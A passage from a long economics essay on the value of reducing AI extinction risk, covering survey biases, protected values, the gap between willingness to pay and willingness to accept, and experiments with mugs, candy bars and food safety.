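| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The offers varied so much from person to person that the true difference between the top and bottom rows could be anything from −$21 to +$37, so a modest increase is possible. But if offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, $80 would have become $8,000. Even someone who cares less about each additional bird should offer clearly more for a hundred times as many.

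People who hunted waterfowl tended to offer more, as did people who agreed that any death of a migratory bird is a serious problem. The sums seem to reflect how much respondents cared about the subject, regardless of how many birds the question mentioned. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) similarly concludes that people often judge value by a notion of importance that leaves out quantity.

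Respondents may have been more reasonable than this suggests, because the questionnaire also told them what share of the region's 8.5 million birds died in the ponds: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Anyone who paid attention to those phrases and skimmed the absolute numbers had little reason to answer differently. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson disputes that this kind of insensitivity is typical.

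Because of this result, the expert panel that reviewed survey methods after the spill demanded a scope test, in which separate groups value smaller and larger amounts of damage. Surveys still don't routinely pass it. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) analysed what Norwegians would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four different sizes, and their baseline analysis was ambiguous about whether the survey passed.

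### Irrelevant cues and different questions

For their 2003 paper *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might really have to buy the products. Those with digits in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

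In another of their experiments, people listened to an unpleasant noise and said how much they would want to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered an offer of 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, and those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. This is a problem for the scope test, because people can respond sensibly to quantity even when the level of their prices is arbitrary. A survey in which people pay more for larger reductions in risk might still get the VSL badly wrong.

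The strength of anchoring is still in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis ran similar experiments with other goods in 2012 and found much weaker effects.

The cost of providing a good can also influence how much people say it is worth. Baron lists cost among the irrelevant factors that affect judgments of value. When Desvousges and colleagues were preparing their questionnaires, they found that many people in their discussion groups were estimating what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Baron also considers it irrelevant whether people or nature caused the damage. This is harder to accept for a risk like AI, because a person who would pay to deflect an asteroid may reasonably think that a company should remove a danger it created.

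Changing the form of the question made an even larger difference. Desvousges and colleagues asked another 1,607 shoppers about centres that would limit the damage from oil spills. Half of them named their own maximum. The others said yes or no to a particular sum between $10 and $1,000 a year. Among those who saw the $1,000 figure, 34% agreed to pay it, but only 3% of the people who named their own maximum went that high. (People also offered no more for centres that dealt with all spills than for centres that dealt only with spills of under 50,000 gallons.)

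The gap could arise because saying yes to a hypothetical bill costs nothing, or because people take a printed figure as a sign of what a reasonable person would pay. The researchers could not tell which form came closer to the true amount, because nobody knows it.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people don't name a sum. A protected value is one that a person says must not be traded for money or other ordinary goods, whatever the amount. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposed that such values express rules about actions rather than judgments about outcomes. Someone whose rule is never to destroy ancient forest breaks it by felling one acre or a thousand, so on this theory the quantity should hardly matter. People with protected values do tend to say that the quantity makes no difference.

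The rule also applies to a person's own conduct, even when following it changes nothing. Lim and Baron describe a question about buying the last share on special offer in a company that does something the respondent objects to. Another buyer is waiting, so refusing will not affect the company, but people with protected values tend to think they should refuse anyway. Lim and Baron gave similar questions to students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States in 1996 and found the same pattern in all three countries. Neither posturing nor mere strength of feeling seemed to explain it.

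The claim that morally motivated people ignore quantity may be too strong. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin found this insensitivity with one method of asking and the reverse with another. The second result makes sense, because someone who cares deeply about fish may want to save as many species as possible.

Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found in three experiments that protected values weigh more heavily against acts than against omissions. In a typical question from this research, participants decide whether to open a dam, which would save 20 species of fish upstream but wipe out two downstream. People who hold a protected value for species are more reluctant to open it. If this carries over to AI, the same person might consider building a dangerous system unacceptable at any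 price but treat funding for safety research as an ordinary budget question.

People can also refuse a trade to show what sort of person they are. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published experiments on taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value such as a life against money. In one story, a hospital administrator could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Readers condemned the administrator for choosing the other needs. They also thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, readers thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide.

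Tetlock's readers condemned putting a price on a life, which is what some surveys ask people to do. Some people may decline to answer because they don't want to be the kind of person who would.

Offering money can reduce support for something that people would otherwise accept. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. Of these residents, 50.8% said they would accept the site. The researchers then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year. Support fell to 24.6%. The size of the payment made no difference, and when the researchers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person accepted.

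In the standard theory, adding a payment can't make an offer less attractive. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many residents had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, and that payment made it a transaction instead. Few residents said they saw a generous offer as a sign of danger, which would have been another explanation. The study covered only one village, and the money was hypothetical. Still, anyone who plans to compensate the public for bearing a risk has to consider that the offer itself may reduce support.

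### How refusals affect an average

An analyst has to turn all these answers into one number. This is what happened to the 1,205 answers about birds:

| Answer | Share of respondents | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A positive sum | 59% | Kept |
| Zero, with no sign of protest | 12% | Kept |
| Zero, as a protest | 8% | Dropped |
| No number | 17% | Dropped |
| A sum that distorted the statistical model | 3% | Dropped |
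| More than a quarter of income, or at least $10,000 | 1% | Dropped |

The remaining answers average about $82 across the three versions. Counting the protest zeros as real zeros would have lowered the average to $74. Restoring the 31 people in the fifth row instead, nearly all of whom named $1,000 or more, would have raised it to at least $112. These people are fewer than 3% of respondents, but including them would raise the average by more than a third while barely changing the median.

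Desvousges and colleagues classed a zero as a protest if, for example, the person said that their household should not have to pay, or wrote that the oil companies should pay for the covers. Someone who gives that reason may value the birds highly. They object to the default entitlement, under which the public must pay for the birds' safety. Dropping the protests leaves only people who accept that the public should pay, and the analyst then reports what those people would pay as the value of the birds.

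Yes-or-no questions make the problem less visible but don't solve it. In the yes-or-no survey on oil spills, the researchers excluded only 2% of answers, because a "no" looks the same whether someone objects to paying or finds the price too high.

An unlimited demand distorts an average more than a zero does. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that if one person gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If two people give infinite value to different things, comparing the totals can't show which to save. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. Because willingness to pay has an upper limit, people who hold a value as absolute make a very large offer or refuse to answer when asked what they would pay. Willingness to accept has no upper limit, and Lim and Baron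 note that refusals are especially common when researchers ask how much people would accept for a loss.

Analysts limit the influence of extreme answers in several ways. Some reject any offer above a set share of income, which was 25% in the bird study but 1% in a survey about another oil spill. Others cut the top and bottom 5% or 10% of answers, or report the median. Bateman and colleagues (1995) compared how different cut-offs change the mean, and recommended a separate strategy for each way of asking. Each of these methods affects the estimate. Most answers are small and a few are huge, so trimming both ends biases the mean, and multiplying the median by the population does not give the total that people would pay.

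Discarding answers above 1% of income may be sensible in a survey about birds, but in a survey about AI it would discard the answers of everyone who agreed with Jones, whose rough calculation has people paying 5% to 10% of their income every year.

### The argument that life should have no price

In their 2004 book *Priceless*, the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argue that governments should not put a price on life at all, so better surveys would not resolve their objection.

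They begin with the step from pricing a risk to pricing a death. Nobody can buy the right to kill a person for the VSL, so it isn't a price in the usual sense. The workers in wage studies had at least some choice and were paid, whereas people who breathe polluted air usually had no choice and get nothing. Wages also reflect only how people act for themselves as workers and consumers. As citizens, the same people may want laws that protect others, and market prices don't measure what those laws are worth to them.

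Ackerman and Heinzerling also object that discounting shrinks the weight given to deaths far in the future, and that harms nobody can quantify tend to drop out of the total. They think the result looks objective but hides moral choices that voters ought to see. They would rather governments require the best available technology in some cases, take precautions against the worst outcomes, and weigh costs and benefits as a whole without converting everything into dollars. Countries already decide military spending in roughly this way.

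The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom Baron and Leshner quote, makes the related objection that people may value some goods as "unique and irreplaceable higher goods", and that cost-benefit analysis ignores the norms that forbid trading them for lower ones.

EPA's decision to stop pricing the health benefits of cleaner air shows a danger in this position. Ackerman and Heinzerling want unpriced lives to count for more than a dollar figure could express, but these lives add nothing to EPA's totals. For their proposal to work, officials would have to stop deciding by the total as well as stop pricing lives.

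A common reply is that every budget implies a price for saving a life, because a government that stops spending on safety at some point has decided that the next life costs too much to save. By Jones's figures, Americans gave up 4% of GDP during Covid in response to a 0.3% risk of death. At today's GDP per head of about $85,000, that is $3,400 each, or about $1.1 million per expected death if their precautions removed the whole risk. Nobody chose that price, which is a small fraction of the value US agencies use for a statistical life, and it would be odd to say that Americans believed in it.

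Comparing such figures can save lives. If a health department spends $20 million on a programme that prevents two deaths when another would have prevented ten, eight more people die than if it had chosen the other programme. But to compare the programmes, the department needs only the cost per life saved, and doesn't have to decide what a life is worth. Someone has to put a price on a life when deciding how large the budget should be. This argument is therefore stronger for dividing a fixed budget among safety programmes than for the question Jones asks about AI.

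### How absolute the refusals are

Another reply to the argument against pricing is that people who call something priceless often don't mean it. Baron and Leshner first read 13 actions to 50 students, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. The students judged 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked for benefits that might justify these actions, the students could often think of some, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

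Lower probabilities had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people played a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. Its possible harms ranged from stomach aches in one of every million people who ate it to the extinction of several wild species, and its benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Baron and Leshner varied the chance of harm and noted when people said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or not even then. These are the shares of cases in which people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain:

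| Chance of harm | Cases with a protected value | Cases without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

Someone whose value was absolute would approve none of these. Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". In a further experiment, the amount of harm mattered as well as its probability. People with protected values accepted a 1 in 10 million chance of a single violation more than half the time. When two of their protected values clashed over which government programme to cut, in about two-thirds of cases they did not think it immoral to sacrifice either one.

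Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs where people are willing to make them, at small probabilities and amounts, and extrapolating to larger ones. This may work for an agency that regulates risks of 1 in 100,000, but it works much less well for AI. The AI researchers' median answers of 5% and 10% are close to the last row of the table, where people with protected values turned the wheat down 92% of the time even though the benefit was certain. The harm in those cases was also far smaller than human extinction. People accept some trade-offs at 1 in 10 million, but this doesn't establish that they have a price at 1 in 10, and Baron and Leshner leave open whether people would accept the extrapolation.

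### Surveys about AI

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people what they would pay or give up to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe or human extinction. The available figures come from models. Growiec and Prettner, for instance, calculate that the planner in their model would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, but this result follows from the utility function they chose.

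Pollsters have asked people how worried they are about AI and which policies they support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is easier to support when respondents aren't asked to pay for it, so the 86% is little evidence of willingness to pay.

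In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about the same time, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to what people want politicians to work on.

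The word "care" in Jain's title is stronger than the poll results support. Voters may doubt that politicians can do anything about AI, or expect the danger to come long after the next election. Some may have said "likely" without much thought. But the poll is still a reason not to infer a large willingness to pay from a frightening answer.

A proper survey would be hard to write. The OECD says that people can give meaningful values only if they believe the programme could work. Even for oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues found that people did not believe response centres would prevent all the damage, so their survey promised to prevent 90% of the damage from smaller spills. A survey about AI would have to describe a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by a stated amount, and experts do not agree on one that would. It would also have to say who pays. If taxpayers would pay, some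 respondents will answer zero and explain that the AI companies should pay instead.

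## Why can the price of safety depend on who holds the right to it?

Survey respondents who refuse to pay for AI safety because they think the companies should pay are claiming a right to safety. If the public has that right, the relevant sum is the least people would accept to give up safety (willingness to accept, or WTA) instead of the most they would pay to get it (willingness to pay, or WTP). For years, most economists expected the two sums to be nearly equal, so that who held the right would hardly affect the value placed on safety.

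### The older view

In 1976, the economist Robert Willig compared WTP and WTA for a change in a price. In standard theory the two differ because paying for something leaves a person a little poorer, while being paid leaves them a little richer. Willig showed that the difference is usually tiny. As a rule of thumb,

gap / benefit ≈ η × benefit / income

The gap is WTA minus WTP. The income elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage increase in how much of a good someone buys when their income rises by 1%. Suppose η is 1 and cheaper train fares are worth $600 a year to a commuter who earns $60,000 a year. The benefit is 1% of income, so the gap is about 1% of the benefit, or $6.

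Textbooks on cost-benefit analysis quickly adopted this result because it let analysts estimate a benefit from an ordinary demand curve without worrying about which of the two sums they were measuring. Carson and Hanemann point out in a 2006 handbook chapter that Willig had explicitly limited the result to price changes, a condition that was later overlooked. People can respond to a price change by buying more or less, but they can't adjust the amount they get when someone else decides how clean the air is or how dangerous AI is.

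In 1980, Alan Randall and John Stoll extended the analysis to changes in quantity. Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, explain the argument. If a good trades in a competitive market with no transaction costs, owning it is as good as having its price in cash. Someone who loses a one-dollar candy bar can buy another for a dollar, and someone who doesn't want theirs can sell it for a dollar. So nobody would pay more than a dollar for a candy bar or demand more than a dollar to give one up. Many economists took this to mean that willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be about equal for other goods too.

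### Things that money can't replace

Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, called that general reading "misconceived". The candy bar argument works only because the owner can replace the bar. When the quantity of a good changes and people can't adjust it themselves, the gap also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other things can take the good's place. In the rule of thumb, a ratio replaces η:

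gap / benefit ≈ (income elasticity / elasticity of substitution) × benefit / income

A candy bar has a very high elasticity of substitution, so the gap vanishes. If that elasticity is 0.1 and the income elasticity is 1, the gap is ten times what Willig's version of the rule gives. The rule is accurate only for benefits that are small compared with income. For larger benefits, the gap can grow without limit, and Shogren and colleagues give its possible range as zero to infinity.

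Eyesight, for example, has few substitutes. A blind person could pay at most everything they have to gain sight, but a sighted person might refuse any sum to go blind. Horowitz and McConnell (2000) find this intuitive in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, but they object that hardly anyone has measured the elasticity of substitution for the goods in question, which makes Hanemann's explanation hard to refute.

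### Why life is such a good

Protection from a small risk of death has good substitutes, because a person can offset that risk by reducing another. A roofer who accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000 can spend some of the money on a safer car and end up about as safe as before. For such risks, willingness to pay for safety and willingness to accept money for giving it up should be close, as the formula for the value of a statistical life implies.

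Replacing lost safety gets harder as the risk grows. Shulman and Thornley put an American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade at about 0.1%. Someone exposed to a 1% risk from AI could therefore make up for only a tenth of it by never getting into a car again. Someone facing a 5% risk would find it very hard to buy enough safety elsewhere at any price.

Any compensation then has to take the form of other goods, which are useful only to the living. Workers in dangerous jobs can leave their extra wages to their children, but extinction would leave no one to inherit. People can enjoy payment for accepting a risk of extinction only until the catastrophe happens, if it does. Even someone with ten times as much to spend can use it only to live more comfortably within one lifetime.

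### How much compensation would be enough

Jones does not calculate willingness to accept (WTA). The derivation here uses Jones's utility function, u(c) = ū − 1/c, which also gave the formula for willingness to pay (WTP), k / (1 + k), where k is the expected loss of life relative to consumption.

The person now starts out with a right to be free of the risk. Let a be the proportion by which their consumption would have to rise for them to accept a risk of death δ. At the least they would accept, the utility gained from consuming more equals the utility lost from the lower chance of survival:

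u((1 + a)c) − u(c) = δ × βV

The left side equals (1/c) × a / (1 + a). Dividing both sides by u′(c) × c, which is 1/c, gives

a / (1 + a) = k

a = k / (1 − k)

This equation differs from the WTP formula only by a minus sign, but it has no solution once k reaches 1, because a / (1 + a) stays below 1 however large a becomes. In Jones's utility function, utility from consumption has a ceiling, ū, and a person who consumes c is only 1/c below it. If the risk lowers their utility by 1/c or more, no payment can make up for it.

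If payment is spread over ten years and remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption, k is 12 times the risk, so it reaches 1 when the risk is one in twelve, or about 8.3%.

The ceiling comes from the utility function that Jones chose. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so some sum is always enough compensation. WTP becomes 1 − e^(−k) and WTA becomes e^k − 1. The table gives both versions as shares of yearly consumption, with life valued at $10 million in each.

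| Risk | WTP, Jones's utility | WTA, Jones's utility | WTP, logarithmic | WTA, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 13.6% | 11.3% | 12.7% |
| 2% | 19% | 32% | 21% | 27% |
| 5% | 37.5% | 150% | 45% | 82% |
| 8% | 49% | 2,400% | 62% | 161% |
| 10% | 55% | no sum is enough | 70% | 232% |

At a risk of 0.1%, the older view is right and the choice of utility function doesn't matter. At 5%, WTA is four times WTP with Jones's function and less than twice WTP with logarithmic utility. Hanemann's ratio explains the difference. In this model it equals θ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value and is 2 for Jones and 1 for logarithmic utility. With θ = 3, no payment would be enough to compensate someone for accepting a risk above about 4.2%.

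The two functions give WTA figures that differ much more than their WTP figures. WTP depends on how much it hurts to consume less than now, and people's behaviour when money is tight gives some evidence of that. WTA at a 5% risk depends on the value of consuming two and a half times as much as now, and at 8% on the value of consuming 25 times as much. Evidence about ordinary purchases can't determine those values, so the 2,400% is best read as a sign that the calculation is close to breaking down.

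### When the default changes the outcome

Suppose an AI project benefits its developers and customers but exposes everyone to a risk. Suppose also that bargaining is free and the only choice is whether to go ahead. As with the workshop's filter, the default entitlement then decides whether the project goes ahead only if its yearly benefit per person exposed lies between the public's WTP and WTA.

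At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, a person with $56,000 to consume would pay up to about $6,000 a year to stop the project and would want at least $7,600 a year to allow it. No matter who holds the right, a project worth $10,000 a year for each person exposed goes ahead and one worth $3,000 stops. Who holds the right changes the outcome only for projects worth between $6,000 and $7,600, although it always determines who pays.

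At a 5% risk, the public would pay $21,000 a year per person to avoid the risk but would require $84,000 to accept it. A project worth $50,000 a year per person would therefore go ahead if the public had to pay to stop it, but not if the developers had to pay for permission. At a 10% risk, the public would pay about $30,500 a year to avoid it, and no payment would be enough for it to accept. The AI researchers' median answers were 5% and 10%, and the means that Jones reports are above 10%. Under standard theory, then, who holds the right makes little difference at Jones's baseline, but it can decide whether a project goes ahead at the risks the researchers gave.

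The second prediction depends on people having to spend the money within the ten years. If they could spread it evenly over the 40 years they have left, with payments ending at death, they would pay 15% of yearly consumption to remove a 5% risk and require 23% to accept it. For a 10% risk, they would pay 26% and require 62%, and some payment would be enough to make them accept any risk below about 23%. Spreading the money narrows the gap between WTP and WTA a great deal at 5%, but WTA is still more than twice WTP at 10%.

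The compensation would have to come from growth, because taking money from some Americans to compensate others can't raise everyone's consumption by 150%. If consumption would otherwise stay flat and only gains within the ten years count, then under Jones's utility function it would take steady, equally shared growth of about 2.6% a year to make up for a 1% risk. A 5% risk would require about 25% a year. That is within the 5% to 40% range that Growiec and Prettner assume after an AI takeover, but the growth would have to start at once and reach everyone.

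Longer life is a closer substitute for lost life than money is. Jones mentions an earlier paper on whether faster growth is worth a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. It found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. As a rough illustration, a 10% chance of losing the 30 years that remain after the danger is an expected loss of three years. Medical advances that gave every survivor another 3.3 years would offset that loss, even though in the table no amount of money is enough at that risk.

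### Losses that weigh more than gains

Psychologists offer another explanation of the gap, which is loss aversion. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people judge an outcome as a change from a reference state, the situation they regard as normal, and that they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The owner of a coffee mug sees selling it as a loss, while a buyer sees getting it as a gain, so the owner asks for more than the buyer offers. This explanation holds even if the shop next door sells the same mug.

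In a simple version, losing some safety weighs twice as much as gaining it, and a dollar counts the same whether people pay it or receive it. WTA is then twice WTP at every level of risk. (If paying also feels like a loss, the ratio is four.) Standard theory gives a very different pattern:

| Risk | WTA / WTP, Jones's utility | WTA / WTP, logarithmic | WTA / WTP, loss aversion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
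| 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1% | 1.27 | 1.13 | 2 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10% | no limit | 3.3 | 2 |

The explanations differ most for the smallest and largest risks in the table. For the small risks that agencies regulate, Hanemann's account predicts almost no gap, while loss aversion predicts a full one. For large risks, the gap in Hanemann's account can become infinite. *Loss of Substitutability*, a note on the same disparity, finds a similar contrast for things that are hard to replace. People demand infinite compensation for losing them in the standard model, but a finite sum under loss aversion.

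The two explanations also differ on whether substitutes matter, which an experiment can test. Shogren and colleagues used a candy bar, which people can easily replace, and food with a lower risk of illness, which they treated as having no close substitute. If Hanemann is right, buyers' and sellers' prices should converge for the candy bar after a few rounds of trading and stay apart for the safer food. Any other pattern would make loss aversion the more attractive explanation.

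Horowitz and McConnell test Hanemann's account in another way, using a relation that the economist Robert Sugden derived. Suppose someone accepts their WTA to go without a mug. They are now exactly as well off as if they had the mug and no payment. With the money in hand, the most they would pay for a mug is therefore the whole of their WTA. The payment has raised their WTP from its old level to the level of their WTA, so each extra dollar of income raised it, on average, by

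1 − WTP / WTA

Suppose a mug's owner asks for three times what a buyer offers. For a lack of substitutes to explain that gap, each extra dollar of income would have to raise WTP for the mug by 67 cents. Someone who won $100 in a lottery would then pay $67 more for the mug, which is implausible. Horowitz and McConnell calculate that the gaps in the experiments they collected would require WTP to rise by at least 80% when income rises by 1%. Studies that measure this directly mostly find a rise of less than 1%, so Horowitz and McConnell conclude that a lack of substitutes cannot explain gaps this large.

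The calculation for AI does much better on the same test. At a 5% risk, the person with $56,000 would pay $21,000 a year for safety. After accepting $84,000 a year to bear the risk, they would have $140,000 and would pay $84,000 of it to be safe again. Each extra dollar therefore raises their WTP by 75 cents on average, which would be absurd for a mug but isn't for a 1 in 20 chance of dying. By Horowitz and McConnell's formula, WTP rises by exactly 2% for each 1% rise in income. That is close to the estimates from comparing American workers over several decades, though well above what most surveys find. If the true figure were 0.5%, people would pay 51% of their consumption to remove a 5% risk and require 69% to accept it, and some sum would be enough to compensate them for any risk. Hanemann's account can therefore fail for mugs and still be right about extinction, but the size of the gap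 it predicts depends on how fast WTP rises with income, which economists have not settled.

Both explanations could apply to the same person. If losing safety weighs twice as much in Jones's utility function, k doubles for WTA while WTP stays the same. The compensation for a 1% risk rises from 13.6% to 32% of consumption, and the risk at which no payment suffices falls from 8.3% to 4.2%. The default might then have a large effect on a loss-averse person's price even at Jones's baseline.

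Uncertainty may widen the gap further. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* notes that nobody would ask or pay more than $20 for a $20 note. It suggests that gaps arise when people don't know what a good is worth to them, since a buyer may regret paying too much. Few people can know what a reduction in AI risk is worth to them when experts disagree about the size of the risk. More information should shrink this part of the gap, but not the part that arises because a life is hard to replace.

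The two main explanations differ over what has to change for the public to demand more. In Hanemann's account, the legal right has to change. If a court ruled that developers needed the public's consent, the relevant sum would switch from WTP to WTA at once, whatever people were used to. Under loss aversion, the ruling would matter only once people had come to regard safety as normal. Someone who remembers life before advanced AI may also feel the new risk as a loss and want compensation for it, even without a legal right to any.

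## How large is the gap in experiments, and does it appear for risks to life?

Standard theory predicts that willingness to accept (WTA) for an easily replaced good, such as a coffee mug, will be close to willingness to pay (WTP), while loss aversion predicts that WTA will be about twice WTP. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested these predictions in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* by having students trade mugs for real money.

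In one experiment with 44 Cornell students, every second student received a mug that sold for $6 at the campus bookstore. Owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the others marked the prices at which they would buy. The researchers announced the price at which supply met demand, repeated the market three more times, and then carried out the trades from one round drawn at random.

Because the mugs were assigned at random, owners should have liked them no more than the other students did. About 11 of the 22 mugs should therefore have changed hands in each round, but only one to four did. The median owner asked for $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that. Markets for boxed pens produced similar results.

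Before trading mugs, the same students had traded tokens redeemable for a stated sum. Buyers and sellers priced the tokens alike, and the predicted number changed hands. The students therefore understood the rules, and bargaining habits can't explain the mug results. Across four such experiments, trading volume was 91% of the predicted level for tokens and 31% for goods.

Kahneman and colleagues concluded that practice did not shrink the gap. Their largest experiment, with 74 students, gives some reason to doubt this, because the median owner asked for 3.8 times the median buyer's offer in the first mug market but only 1.8 times in the fifth.

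Loss aversion still predicts a ratio of about two. According to Healthcare Economist's blog post *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), a newer meta-analysis found that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains on average, with a 95% range of 1.82 to 2.10.

### Averages of 7 and 3.3

The gap is much larger for many other goods. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) collected 45 studies containing 208 experiments and divided the mean WTA in each by the mean WTP.

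| Type of good | Experiments | Average WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 46 | 10.4 |
| Health and safety | 32 | 10.1 |
| Ordinary private goods | 59 | 2.9 |
| Lotteries | 25 | 2.1 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 39 | 2.0 |
| All | 201 | 7.2 |

The gap is larger for goods that are less like things people buy in a shop. Studies about where to put facilities such as nuclear waste sites are a partial exception, with an average of 4.1. Horowitz and McConnell, who had only four such experiments, suggest that participants already felt they had a say over the site, which made the decision more like one about their own property.

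Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, found an average ratio of only 3.3, mainly because they used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ratios, while Horowitz and McConnell used the ordinary mean. If nine experiments find a ratio of 2 and a tenth finds 100, the ordinary mean is 11.8 and the geometric mean is 3.0.

The older data are as skewed as this example. Half of Horowitz and McConnell's ratios were below 2.6, but a tenth were above 10.5 and the largest was 113. The distribution they report implies that the geometric mean of their ratios is between 2.4 and 5.0, so the two reviews may not disagree much about the typical experiment. However, Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller gaps in more recent studies, and changes in the studies' characteristics explain only part of the decline.

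The geometric mean better represents a typical experiment. It is probably too low for AI, because it includes experiments with mugs and lotteries, and both reviews found larger gaps for public goods than for ordinary private goods.

In both reviews, the gap also appears with real money and is smaller among students than among the general public, so hypothetical questions and student subjects can't fully explain it. Horowitz and McConnell found larger gaps with methods that give people a reason to answer honestly, while Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. Tunçel and Hammitt also found smaller gaps among people with experience of valuing the good, though Horowitz and McConnell had considered the evidence for this weak.

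### Candy bars and contaminated food

Shogren and colleagues tested the effects of experience and substitutes together, with 142 students at Iowa State University. Buyers started with a small piece of candy worth about 10 cents and bid to exchange it for a candy bar worth about 50 cents. Sellers started with the bar and named the sum they would want for the reverse exchange. In the buyers' auction, the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the exchange was worth to them.

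In the first of five rounds, sellers asked for 51 cents on average and buyers offered 40. By the third round the gap was a cent, and both groups stayed close to 40 cents, the difference between the shop prices.

The students then received $15 and a lunch. Buyers had ordinary food with a typical chance of contamination, and bid to exchange it for screened food with a 1 in 100 million chance of making them ill. Sellers started with the screened food. Students had to eat whichever lunch they ended up with before they could leave with their money. After ten rounds, the researchers told them the odds of illness, the symptoms and the cost of a mild case, and then ran ten more rounds.

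Each student faced one of five pathogens. The averages below leave out the highest and lowest bidder in each group.

| Pathogen | Chance of illness from ordinary food | WTP, round 1 | WTA, round 1 | WTP, rounds 17–20 | WTA, rounds 17–20 | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campylobacter | 1 in 125,000 | $0.53 | $4.63 | $0.88 | $2.29 | 2.6 |
| Salmonella | 1 in 137,000 | $0.55 | $1,572 | $0.56 | $1.23 | 2.2 |
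| Staphylococcus aureus | 1 in 174,000 | $1.02 | $4.08 | $0.91 | $3.33 | 3.7 |
| Trichinella spiralis | 1 in 2.6 million | $0.44 | $7.08 | $0.82 | $5.42 | 6.6 |
| Clostridium perfringens | 1 in 26 million | $0.57 | $19.40 | $0.43 | $2.00 | 4.7 |

The gap for safer food persisted through 20 rounds, but it was not statistically significant for Staphylococcus at the end, and it was significant for Trichinella only when the extreme bidders were excluded.

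The salmonella row shows how unreliable a first answer can be. The averages imply that one student first asked for about $20,000 and another, whom the table leaves out, for about $100,000. By the last rounds the average for the whole group, including the extreme bidders, was $1.62. A survey usually records only first answers. (The first-round ratio in this row, 2,858, was so extreme that Horowitz and McConnell dropped it from their review.)

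Shogren and colleagues also repeated the auction with university mugs, because Kahneman and colleagues had found a lasting gap for mugs. In the first round, sellers asked for about 2.8 times what buyers offered, but by the fourth the two amounts were almost equal. The result was the same whether or not sellers knew they could buy another mug just outside the door.

The type of auction may explain the conflict. In a later experiment by Shogren and others, which Horowitz and McConnell describe, the gap shrank in a second-price auction but not in one where the price is drawn at random. Students in a second-price auction see the winning price after every round, so they may learn how much others are asking as well as what the mug is worth to them.

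*Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Adamowicz, Bhardwaj and Macnab, 1993) only partly supports Hanemann's idea that the gap depends on substitutes. Having a substitute available narrowed the gap but did not close it.

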